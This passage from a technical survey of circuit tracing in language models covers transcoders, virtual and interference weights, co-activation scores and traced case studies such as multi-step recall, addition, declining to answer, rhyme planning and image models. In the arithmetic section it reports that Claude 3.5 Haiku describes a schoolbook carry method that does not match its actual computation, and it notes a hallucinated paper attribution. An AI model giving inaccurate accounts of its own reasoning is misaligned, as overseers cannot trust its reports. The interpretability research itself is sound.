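| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The two cosines compare the target's decoder vector with those of the state feature and the update feature. In Pythia, a high cosine between update and target often indicated a strong causal effect, but most strong effects occurred without one. Of the triples with an update–target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 13.8% of the rest. These high-cosine triples accounted for only about 6% of all strong effects.

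Similarity was a much better guide to strong effects in Gemma. The 30,000 triples with the highest cosine between update and target included 68.2% of the strong effects that Droste and colleagues had found. The top 30,000 by the cosine between state and target included only 13.8%. The results for the two models aren't directly comparable, however, because the Gemma test covered only the triples with the highest interaction scores.

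The ablation removes only the update feature $u$, so it shows that $u$ affects $t$ on tokens where the state feature $s$ is active, but not that $t$ depends on $s$. Testing that would require comparing the effect with tokens where $s$ is inactive, or removing $s$ while holding $u$ fixed. In a smaller experiment on 4,096 highly ranked pairs, removing $s$ strongly changed $u$ in 91.9% of cases. This suggests that many triples could be chains in which $s$ activates $u$ and $u$ activates $t$, without any direct contribution from $s$.

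The criterion for a strong effect may also be lenient. Pythia's dictionaries have 33,024 features with 100 active per token, so an average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens. If such a feature has the same activation whenever it is active, and the standard deviation is computed over all tokens, then two standard deviations are only about 11% of that activation. An effect that counts as strong may therefore leave most of the target feature's activation in place.

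The dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector would have been a stronger baseline than decoder cosine. Removing $u$ changes the preactivation of $t$ by $-a_u (d_u \cdot e_t)$, which depends on the target's encoder vector, while the cosine uses its decoder vector. The study is therefore good evidence against using decoder similarity to predict the effect, but it doesn't show that the weights can't predict it. Even the dot product wouldn't capture every effect in Pythia, where the TopK rule makes features compete to be active.

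The study covers only MLP updates and one pair of layers in each model. The filtering also discards most candidates before any ablation (in Pythia, it reduced 199 million triples to 262,735), so the results don't show what share of all feature interactions similarity would miss.

### Suppressed features

Suppression is harder to find than the other cases because a suppressed feature is inactive. Activation correlation doesn't help much, because a feature that always switches another one off has almost the same correlation with it as an unrelated rare feature does. Droste and colleagues count an effect as strong whether it raises or lowers activation, so their total may include some suppression, but they don't report how much.

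Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing two similar prompts and looking for features that are active on only one of them. A researcher can then add these features to the graph for the other prompt and look for negative edges into them. If the researcher can't think of a suitable second prompt, they suggest ablating the active features and watching for inactive ones that switch on.

### Why the model has to keep rewriting information

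A feature that the residual stream carries unchanged can still lose influence. In many models, the stream's norm grows exponentially with depth. Ameisen and colleagues report this growth in their 18-layer model and cite Heimersheim and Turner, who observed it in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. Attention layers and MLPs read a normalized version of the stream, so as the norm grows, an unchanged feature makes up a smaller share of what they read.

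Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 10. After the stream is normalized to length 1, the feature's contribution has length 0.2. If the stream later grows to length 40 and no layer changes the feature's contribution, its normalized length falls to 0.05. To restore it to 0.2, the layers in between have to add a vector of length 6 in the same direction.

Heimersheim and Turner conjecture that this growth lets later layers outweigh old information by writing new information at a larger scale, instead of deleting the old information by writing its negative. Later layers would then have to amplify any old information the model still needs by detecting it and writing it again.

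The JumpReLU thresholds in Gemma's dictionaries fit this account. Balagansky and colleagues found that the average threshold grows with the norm of the residual stream. A contribution of fixed size could therefore fall below the threshold of the matching feature at a later layer, and the feature would seem to disappear even though no layer had removed it.

### Two readings of the Copenhagen chain

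Amplification probably explains the seven-step path of Copenhagen features, mentioned earlier, that a CLT collapsed into layer 1 on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

On one reading, the CLT has removed redundancy. All seven steps keep "Copenhagen" strong enough for later layers to use, so a reader learns little about how the model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark by seeing the same feature seven times. The CLT merges the copies without any clustering afterwards.

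In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature as well as later copies of themselves, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the following layers. A Copenhagen feature at one layer can activate a Denmark feature at a later layer, which can activate another Copenhagen feature later still. This feedback doesn't form a loop, because information only moves forward through the layers. The CLT graph doesn't show these interactions. If the original model works this way, the CLT attributes effects to the layer-1 features that depend partly on the Denmark features.

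The two accounts can agree on the prompt but predict different results for an intervention. Suppose a late Copenhagen signal has strength 4, with 2 coming from the earlier Copenhagen features and 2 from a Denmark feature. A CLT could reproduce the whole signal with a layer-1 Copenhagen feature that writes 4 at that depth. If a researcher removes the Denmark feature, the first account predicts that the signal falls to 2, while the CLT predicts that it stays at 4.

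Some of the intermediate work must be real, because each of the model's MLPs writes only at its own layer. An MLP that strengthens "Copenhagen" at layer 8 has to respond to something in the stream at that layer, which could be the old Copenhagen signal, the Denmark signal or both. Ameisen and colleagues leave open whether the original model has the feedback. Suppressing the Denmark directions at intermediate layers of that model and then measuring the later Copenhagen signal would help to settle the question.

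## Edges that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. To find out what usually activates a feature, a researcher could trace many prompts and compare the graphs, or read the connections from the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe units and edges that are valid on every input as the "North Star" of circuit research, and they acknowledge that their own graphs do not reach this goal.

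### The constant part of an edge

An attribution edge from a feature $s$ of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to a later feature $t$ is the sum of a residual-direct contribution, which stays in the residual stream, and an attention-direct contribution, which passes through attention heads. Influence that passes through other features takes several edges. The residual-direct contribution is $a_s V_{st}$, where $V_{st}$ is the virtual weight from the section on transcoders. $V_{st}$ is the same on every prompt, so it is the obvious candidate for a global edge.

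The attention-direct contribution also contains constants. For a single head $h$, $e_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s$ is fixed, but on each prompt it is multiplied by the head's attention weight. It therefore means little unless one knows when the head attends from one position to the other, and chains of several heads add many more such numbers. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues leave attention out of their global weights. This is a serious omission because some connections depend entirely on attention. In the acronym example, "Digital" promotes the letter D at a later token, and the virtual weights can't account for that connection.

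### Large weights that do nothing

Even for residual-direct connections, the largest virtual weights can be misleading. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of its strongest connections led to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

They attribute this to interference, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied in small networks. If features share too few dimensions, the weights between them have to share those dimensions too. Take a network that only has to copy each of five features to itself through a two-dimensional space. It can space their directions 72° apart. With vectors of length 1, each feature then has these weights:

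- to itself: 1
- to each of its two neighbours: cos 72° ≈ 0.31
- to each of the other two: cos 144° ≈ −0.81

The task requires only the five weights of 1. The other 20 are side effects of the shortage of space, but someone who saw only the weights could easily mistake −0.81 for inhibition that the task requires.

Olah and colleagues also trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The weights that the task required were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

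To see how common unused weights are in a language model, Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features of the 18-layer model and checked all their connections against about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because those connections might be used in rarer text.

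### Weighting a connection by how often it is used

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the two features are active together. The simpler version is expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average residual-direct contribution from $s$ to $t$ over all tokens, counting the contribution as zero wherever $t$ is inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed the same quantity.

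Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer to give more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Suppose a game-name feature is active on 10 of 1,000 tokens, with activation 4 on five of them and 1 on the other five. Four invented sources write to it:

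| Source | Where it is active | Activation | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board games | the five tokens where the target is strong | 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| Sports news | the five tokens where the target is weak | 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| Tax law | 20 tokens where the target is off | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | every token | 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The tax law feature has by far the largest virtual weight, but both corrections reduce that weight to zero because the feature is never active at the same time as the target. TWERA also separates the board games feature from the sports news feature, which ERA ranks equally.

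Sorting the real game-name feature's connections by TWERA put many more interpretable ones at the top. It filtered out many unrelated concepts and kept the two clearest connections from the original list, one to another game-name feature and one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

### What co-activation gets wrong

One problem is that an always-active source can get the highest score despite a tiny weight, as in the last row of the table. This source does add 1 to the target's preactivation, but it does so on every token, so it can't explain why the target is active on these ten tokens and not on the others. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections like this, with extremely small virtual weights and high TWERA scores. The correction therefore changes which connections look important, in addition to removing interference.

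*Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA's scores depend on the dataset used to compute the co-activation statistics, which limits it as a weight-based method. In the example, a corpus of tax cases about game publishers could move the tax law connection back to the top of the list.

Inhibition is harder to detect with these measures. Suppose another source has a virtual weight of −3 to the game-name feature and an activation of 2 on 20 tokens where the game-name feature would otherwise have a preactivation of 4. The source lowers the preactivation to −2, which switches the game-name feature off on all 20. The two features are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero, as they are for tax law. Stronger suppression is therefore harder to distinguish from interference.

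One can avoid this by asking what the target would do without the connection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) pass the altered preactivation through the activation rule $\sigma$:

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - \sigma\big(\pi_t - a_s V_{st}\big)$$

In the example, $a_t = 0$ and $\pi_t = -2$. Removing the contribution of −6 gives a preactivation of 4, so with a ReLU rule the connection's effect is −4. The drawback is that this calculation has to run separately on every token where the source is active, while ERA and TWERA multiply the virtual weight by one statistic per pair of features.

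### Checking weights against the model's loss

Co-activation shows that a connection carries a signal, but the signal could still be noise that worsens the model's predictions. Turner and colleagues tested this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to its MLP and calculated all of the about 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those through attention.

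They gave each weight two scores. Its helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness measures how much it changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, which has probability $p_j$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

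A large weight can therefore be ineffective if the token it promotes is never plausible. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which promote plausible continuations in capitals. Filtering by co-activation alone couldn't have removed it, because a logit is always active.

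Large weights aren't always misleading, however. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text were helpful, and promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. The most effective weights in the model were also overwhelmingly helpful, though those in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the weights, the loss rose only 0.01 from about 3.38. But the remaining 30% is about 100 million weights, over 30 times as many as the model has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights lowered the loss on average, although some of those effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An estimated 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the summed helpfulness.

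This is the clearest evidence so far that interference weights exist in a trained language model, though the model is tiny. It suggests that better filters won't be enough to make global circuits readable. Turner and colleagues report that effectiveness gives similar results to expected attribution, and they think finding better units than the current tokens and features would help more than refining the score. They also mention sparsely connected CLTs, which limit each feature to a few upstream connections during training instead of filtering the connections afterwards.

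All these scores rate weights one at a time, but removing many together can have a different effect. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses the toy model of Olah and colleagues, keeps only the $k$ highest-ranked weights and measures the loss as $k$ varies. Interference degraded the rankings by both virtual weight and TWERA. A learned ranking did best, and its pruned network reached a lower loss than the original, as one would expect after removing harmful weights. It is unclear whether this works with millions of features.

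### Global edges within arithmetic

Another approach leaves the virtual weights unchanged and restricts the set of features. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least 10. In the 18-layer model, that left 2,931 features, which form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with 50 trillion for the full dictionary of 10 million features.

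Most of the connections in this smaller set were interpretable. Features for one of the two numbers feed into what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, each of which responds to a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed into features for properties of the sum. For instance, a feature that promotes answers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The graph for the prompt "36+59=" is one instance of this general circuit.

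Restricting the domain has an advantage over TWERA because it keeps an inhibitory connection between two features as long as each is active somewhere in the domain, even if the two are never active together. For the same reason, some interference could remain between features that respond to different addition problems. In arithmetic, researchers can check for this by testing each feature on every problem.

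Some global connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku made sense. For example, features for harmful requests in general had global inputs from features for many specific kinds of harm. But Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections difficult to understand.

### A graph for a biology textbook

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, apply the same idea to ordinary prose. They start with the features active on a biology textbook and compare that activity with the same features' activity on world history and geology textbooks. An automated review then keeps the features that represent recognizable biological concepts. This removes features for punctuation, formatting and general textbook style.

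To connect the remaining features, they use SAEs with about 65,000 features each at layers 20 and 21 of a Gemma model, and a transcoder with about 16,000 features between them. Each transcoder feature $k$ has an encoder vector $r_k$ and a decoder vector $w_k$. The prompt-independent weight from an SAE feature $s$ at layer 20 to an SAE feature $t$ at layer 21 is

$$M_{st} = \sum_k \max(0,\, d_s \cdot r_k)\;\max(0,\, w_k \cdot e_t)$$

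The first factor measures how well $s$ activates the transcoder feature $k$, and the second measures how well $k$ activates $t$. For a particular sentence, Winnicki and colleagues count a term only on tokens where $s$, $k$ and $t$ are all active, and multiply it by the activation of $k$.

These edges are less precise than those in an attribution graph. The sentence version records only whether $s$ is active, so two sources with activations of 1 and 10 get the same credit if they align equally well with $r_k$, even though one supplies ten times as much input. The formula also discards all inhibition and omits what the residual stream carries directly from one layer to the next. Winnicki and colleagues describe the weights as proxies and say the most important extension would be to derive edges from attribution.

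Their main result concerns a separate graph, which links features that occur in the same sentences. Different chapters of the textbook occupy different regions of this graph, and sections within a chapter overlap but remain distinguishable. The filtering step had already favoured features concentrated in particular chapters, which probably helped separate them. The result supports the choice of features but doesn't show whether removing a feature at layer 20 would change one at layer 21.

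### Merging graphs from many prompts

Virtual weights omit attention, but the edges in attribution graphs account for it, so another option is to trace many prompts and combine their graphs. Token positions differ between prompts, so the graphs have to be matched by feature. Even then, different but similar features may be active on different prompts, as with the features that promote "during".

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of the same fact. For each phrasing $p$, it adds up a feature's scores over all token positions and divides by the prompt's median to get $\Phi(p)$. It then takes a power mean over the $m$ phrasings:

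$$\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{p} \Phi(p)^{\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}$$

The exponent $\rho$ affects which features rank highly. Suppose one feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, and another scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest. Their ordinary averages are equal. With $\rho = \tfrac{1}{2}$, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the feature that recurs ranks higher. With $\rho = 2$, the scores are 1 and 2, so the feature with a strong effect on a single phrasing ranks higher. The method ranks features but doesn't merge the edges between them.

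Merging edges would cause the same cancellation as averaging SAE edges over varied text. *Circuit-Diff* avoids a similar problem by discarding features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings, but this also discards any feature whose role depends on the wording. Contributions can also cancel when Mazur and colleagues sum a feature's edges over the positions in an image. They sum only after tracing the graph, because otherwise a source whose contributions cancelled would be left out of it.

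It would make sense to take the same precaution with prompts by tracing each one separately, then recording how often an edge appears and averaging its positive and negative values separately. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 Wikipedia graphs, which shows that tracing on this scale is feasible, but they treated each graph on its own.

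## What traced graphs show about particular behaviours

Most of what circuit tracing has shown about how models produce their answers comes from single prompts, because researchers still rarely merge graphs from many prompts. Many of the best-known cases are in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which traced Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

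Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the successful cases they published a biased sample. However, they fixed the labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. A case can therefore show that a mechanism exists in the model, but not how common it is.

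The interventions usually set a group of features (a supernode) to a negative multiple of its original activation. Changes in the model's output are the best evidence, because the intervention method itself produces some of the changes in other features.

### Serial steps: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

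The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. On the two-step route, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote a group of "say Austin" features and the output directly. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which also feed into the "say Austin" features. On the shortcut, "Dallas" features have direct positive edges to the "say Austin" features.

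When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened but "say a capital" barely changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" barely changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals.

The best test was to swap one state's features for another's. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching group of California features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the later features must have been responding to the state rather than to the city. Similar swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some required activating the replacement features more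 strongly.

The swap provides less evidence about the shortcut. The "Dallas" features were still active and presumably still promoted "Austin", but not enough to keep it as the answer. The injected features may have been stronger than the ones they replaced, so this result doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes on the unaltered prompt. The graph is therefore the only evidence for the direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

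There is good evidence that Haiku isn't the only model that uses the two-step route. Birardi and Paulo's swaps between US states in Gemma-2-2B, described earlier, usually produced the intended capital.

### Parallel paths: 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Two main kinds of path run side by side:

- The magnitude path estimates the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 activates one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for sums near 92.
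- The ones-digit path finds the last digit. A feature for a number ending in 9 activates one for adding such a number, which activates one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. That feature activates one for sums ending in 5.

Neither path determines the answer alone, but if the magnitude path narrows the sum to between 90 and 99 and the other path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

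When asked how it got the answer, Haiku describes the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model's explanation doesn't match its computation.

The middle feature on each path is one of the lookup-table features described in the previous section. The model needs this extra step because of how a feature adds up its inputs. If attention patterns and normalization stay the same across problems, the preactivation of a feature that reads the two numbers $x$ and $y$ directly has one part from each number and a constant:

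$$\pi(x, y) = g(x) + h(y) + b$$

For any four numbers, it follows that

$$\pi(x, y) + \pi(z, w) = \pi(x, w) + \pi(z, y)$$

If the feature is active on $x + y$ and on $z + w$, both terms on the left of the equation are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active on $x + w$ or $z + y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in a single step from features of the separate numbers.

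A lookup feature can satisfy the constraint because it only has to recognize one combination. Suppose the feature has a bias of −3, and a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 each add 2 to its preactivation. The preactivation is 1 when both are present, −1 when only one is, and −3 when neither is. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can combine several such lookup features.

The constraint applies to ordinary MLP neurons as well as transcoder features, but not to neurons in gated MLPs, which multiply two values. If a transcoder finds lookup features in a model with gated MLPs, they could therefore reflect the transcoder's design more than the model's.

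Interventions confirmed that the two paths are largely separate. Suppressing the ones-digit features for either number weakened the rest of the ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact, and suppressing the low-precision features did the reverse.

The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change and the tens digit would stay the same, but it didn't predict the new last digit. With the features for "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get a last digit of 8. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the features for "ends in 9" are suppressed, because 6 + 6 = 12. But the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the first result.

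A more specific prediction held on text that contains no explicit sum. The lookup feature for 6 + 9 is also active in some academic citations. One cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this lookup feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's output changed from 1995 to 1998. Suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through the later sum features was strong enough to change the answer. It remains unknown how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

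Lookup features can also supply an intermediate result. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues infer from the graph that the features for 4 + 5 promote the output "9" but also feed the features that carry out the multiplication.

### Inhibition: declining to answer

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it responds with an apology that it can't find a record of him.

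In the Batkin graph, a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology. Features active in any human-assistant conversation activate this group directly, so declining seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features further activate the group. On the Jordan prompt, features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which have negative edges to the "can't answer" group.

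The model answers "Basketball" partly because its "can't answer" features are off, but an ordinary graph for that answer would not show this. An inactive feature writes nothing to the residual stream, so it has no outgoing edges, and tracing backwards from the output never reaches it.

An example with invented numbers shows how a second prompt helps. Suppose a "can't answer" feature has no bias, any conversation contributes 4 to its preactivation, and an unknown name contributes 2. On the Batkin prompt, the preactivation is 4 + 2 = 6, so the feature is active. The Jordan prompt has no unknown name, and known-entity features contribute −7, so the preactivation is 4 − 7 = −3 and the feature is off. Because the edge formula decomposes the preactivation, it works equally well when the feature is off and gives the −7 contribution from the known-entity features.

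This is the comparison of similar prompts described earlier, with the Batkin prompt used to find inactive features to examine on the Jordan prompt. A researcher has to suspect inhibition before choosing the second prompt, whereas an ordinary graph can reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the inhibition in both directions. Activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

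Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, although, judging by the graph, it should push the model in that direction. The interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain one hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were also active here, though more weakly. Suppressing them substantially made the "can't answer" features stronger and eventually led the model to decline. When the prompt named the less famous researcher Josh Batson, none of the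 "known answer" features were active and the model declined without intervention.

This suggests that a familiar name can suppress the "can't answer" features even when the model lacks the information to answer. This suppression may cause some hallucinations, but the evidence covers only a few names.

### Planning: a rhyme before its line

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

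In the graph for "rabbit", important features are active on the newline token, before the second line begins. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with "it", which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then have positive edges to "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

The researchers tested whether position matters by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injecting a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened on the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and 70% of the lines ended with the injected word. That figure may be slightly too high, since one example they print as a success ends in "hare".

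The new endings often didn't rhyme. With "green" injected, for example, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The injected features therefore controlled the last word even when it broke the rhyme.

The features for a candidate word also affected the words that came before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activate features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different transition, one that suits "habit". This confirms that the candidate word influences earlier words, but the evidence for the role of the comparison features comes from the graph.

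Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Planning in open models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* looks for similar mechanisms in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The work isn't fully independent of the Haiku studies, because Ameisen is one of its two authors, but anyone can repeat it on the open models.

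One definition of planning sets two conditions. The first, forward planning, requires that a feature for a future word cause the model to produce that word later. The second, backward planning, requires that the feature also cause the model to write text that leads up to the word. Being able to predict a future word from the model's activations is not enough to meet either condition, since the model may not use that information.

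The simplest test is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". In the graph for the 14-billion-parameter model, "accountant" features activate features that promote the start of that word. Those features activate "say an" features, which promote "an".

The two smallest models always predicted "a", and only the largest predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Setting the planning features to zero made the models less likely to predict "an" in cases they had originally got right. In cases they had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while amplifying random features didn't help. Amplifying the planning features improved even the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have part of the mechanism. Neither intervention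 had much effect when "a" was correct, perhaps because "a" is the more common article and the models can predict it without the planning features.

The "accountant" features could in principle promote "an" directly, without the "say an" features. To test this, the researchers changed the planning features again while freezing all the others. The effects were much weaker, so much of the influence must pass through other features. It most likely passes through the "say an" features, but this experiment can't confirm that because freezing everything else blocks all indirect routes at once.

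In another task, the model had to choose "is" after "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", and the mechanism was similar. The smaller models could do the subtraction but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". A task that required choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" was less successful. The planning features in that task responded to the English word for the noun, which has no grammatical gender.

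The largest model's graphs for couplets differed from Haiku's. The model rhymed the second line about 60% of the time, and its graphs show little planning at the start of that line. Towards the end of the line, "near end of line" features direct attention to the end of the first line, and features for its rhyme sound become active again and promote a matching word. Separate interventions supported the roles of the "near end of line" and "end of line" features.

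To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and injected those from another couplet. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of planning.

The test for backward planning was stricter than the one in the Haiku study. If the model had written its new line to lead up to the new rhyme, that line should make the rhyme easier to produce than the original line does. The researchers removed the last word from both lines and had the model finish each one with the same injected features. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line. The injected features had changed the line's wording, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme noticeably more likely.

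Haiku may plan further ahead because it is more capable, but the studies also used different tests and types of transcoder. In a few couplets, features for a specific word, such as "night", were active in the larger Qwen-3 models shortly before a phrase like "in the night". Injecting such features into ordinary stories sometimes produced the whole phrase, so planning a few words ahead may develop before planning a whole line ahead.

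### A known computation in GPT-2

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire applied the method to the year-completion task that Dunefsky and colleagues also used, with the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it.

Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, built a graph for this one prompt and took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the ten likeliest outputs. It then calculated how much each feature promotes every possible year, for all starting years, and chose some of the clearest features to describe:

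- The top-ranked input to "18" promotes years above 12, and especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. It would promote 62 even after 1790.
- Another feature contributes only when the starting year is between 6 and 14, and a third only when it is 11.
- One feature promotes even years after an odd starting year. In ordinary text, it is active before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons".
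- One highly ranked feature promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones, which seems to work against the task.

Some of these features resemble entries in a table more than a general comparison. That may result from choosing them from a single prompt, since other starting years could have narrow features of their own. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might produce a cleaner circuit.

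The study reports no interventions. It covers only features at the last token and their direct contributions to the output, so it doesn't test whether any feature activates another. It shows that a separately trained CLT yields features relevant to the task without the laborious experiments that the earlier study required, but it doesn't confirm the mechanism or explain the differences from the neuron account.

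### Models that read images

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extends the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model that converts each image into 256 tokens and processes them along with the text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLPs on a mixture of text, captioned images and questions about images.

Labelling features is harder for image tokens because they don't correspond to words. The researchers looked at the images that activated a feature most strongly and mapped which regions the model's image encoder attended to. Human experts then grouped the features and drew the circuits.

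Features that combine what something looks like with what it means appeared only in the higher layers. The researchers also traced a visual arithmetic problem, a hallucination about six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle.

The researchers tested circuits by changing individual features and by transplanting parts of one circuit into another. They ran these experiments on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, so the results can show that the features affect this replacement model but are only indirect evidence about the original. They judged the changes in output by inspection, which gives no success rate to compare with those for text models.

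### Models that generate images

The tests by Mazur and colleagues in the image generator FLUX.1 are more informative. The model turns noise into an image over several denoising steps (four in their experiments). It processes image and text in separate streams that exchange information through attention, so edges can run in either direction between text features and image features.

Each graph explains one feature at one layer, position and denoising step, not the finished image, and covers only the first 16 of the model's 57 blocks. The interventions, however, run through the whole model, with only the MLP that contains the altered feature replaced by its transcoder. The researchers judge the effect on the final image.

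To select their cases, the researchers inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and kept a graph if it suggested a hypothesis they could test, whether or not the intervention later worked. The selection therefore depended less on successful interventions, but it still favoured graphs that people could interpret.

The graphs showed that early denoising steps depend more on the prompt and later ones more on the developing image. Other researchers had already found this shift by different methods, so this result is a useful check on the graphs.

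In ten of the intervention experiments, annotators compared pairs of images generated from the same random starting noise, one with the intervention and one without. They answered a fixed question about each pair without knowing which image was which. Five experiments had three annotators, who agreed well, and the other five had only one.

One experiment compared edges with co-activation for choosing which features to change. The aim was to correct a color prior, presumably a tendency to draw an object in its usual color whatever the prompt asks for. With the same number of changes, changing features chosen from the graph corrected the color more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen by co-activation with the target. The result held in a second version of FLUX.1, and the effect was in the same direction in a third model,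 SD3.5-medium, but only a vision-language model judged the results for these two models.

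## How well edges predict the effect of changing a feature

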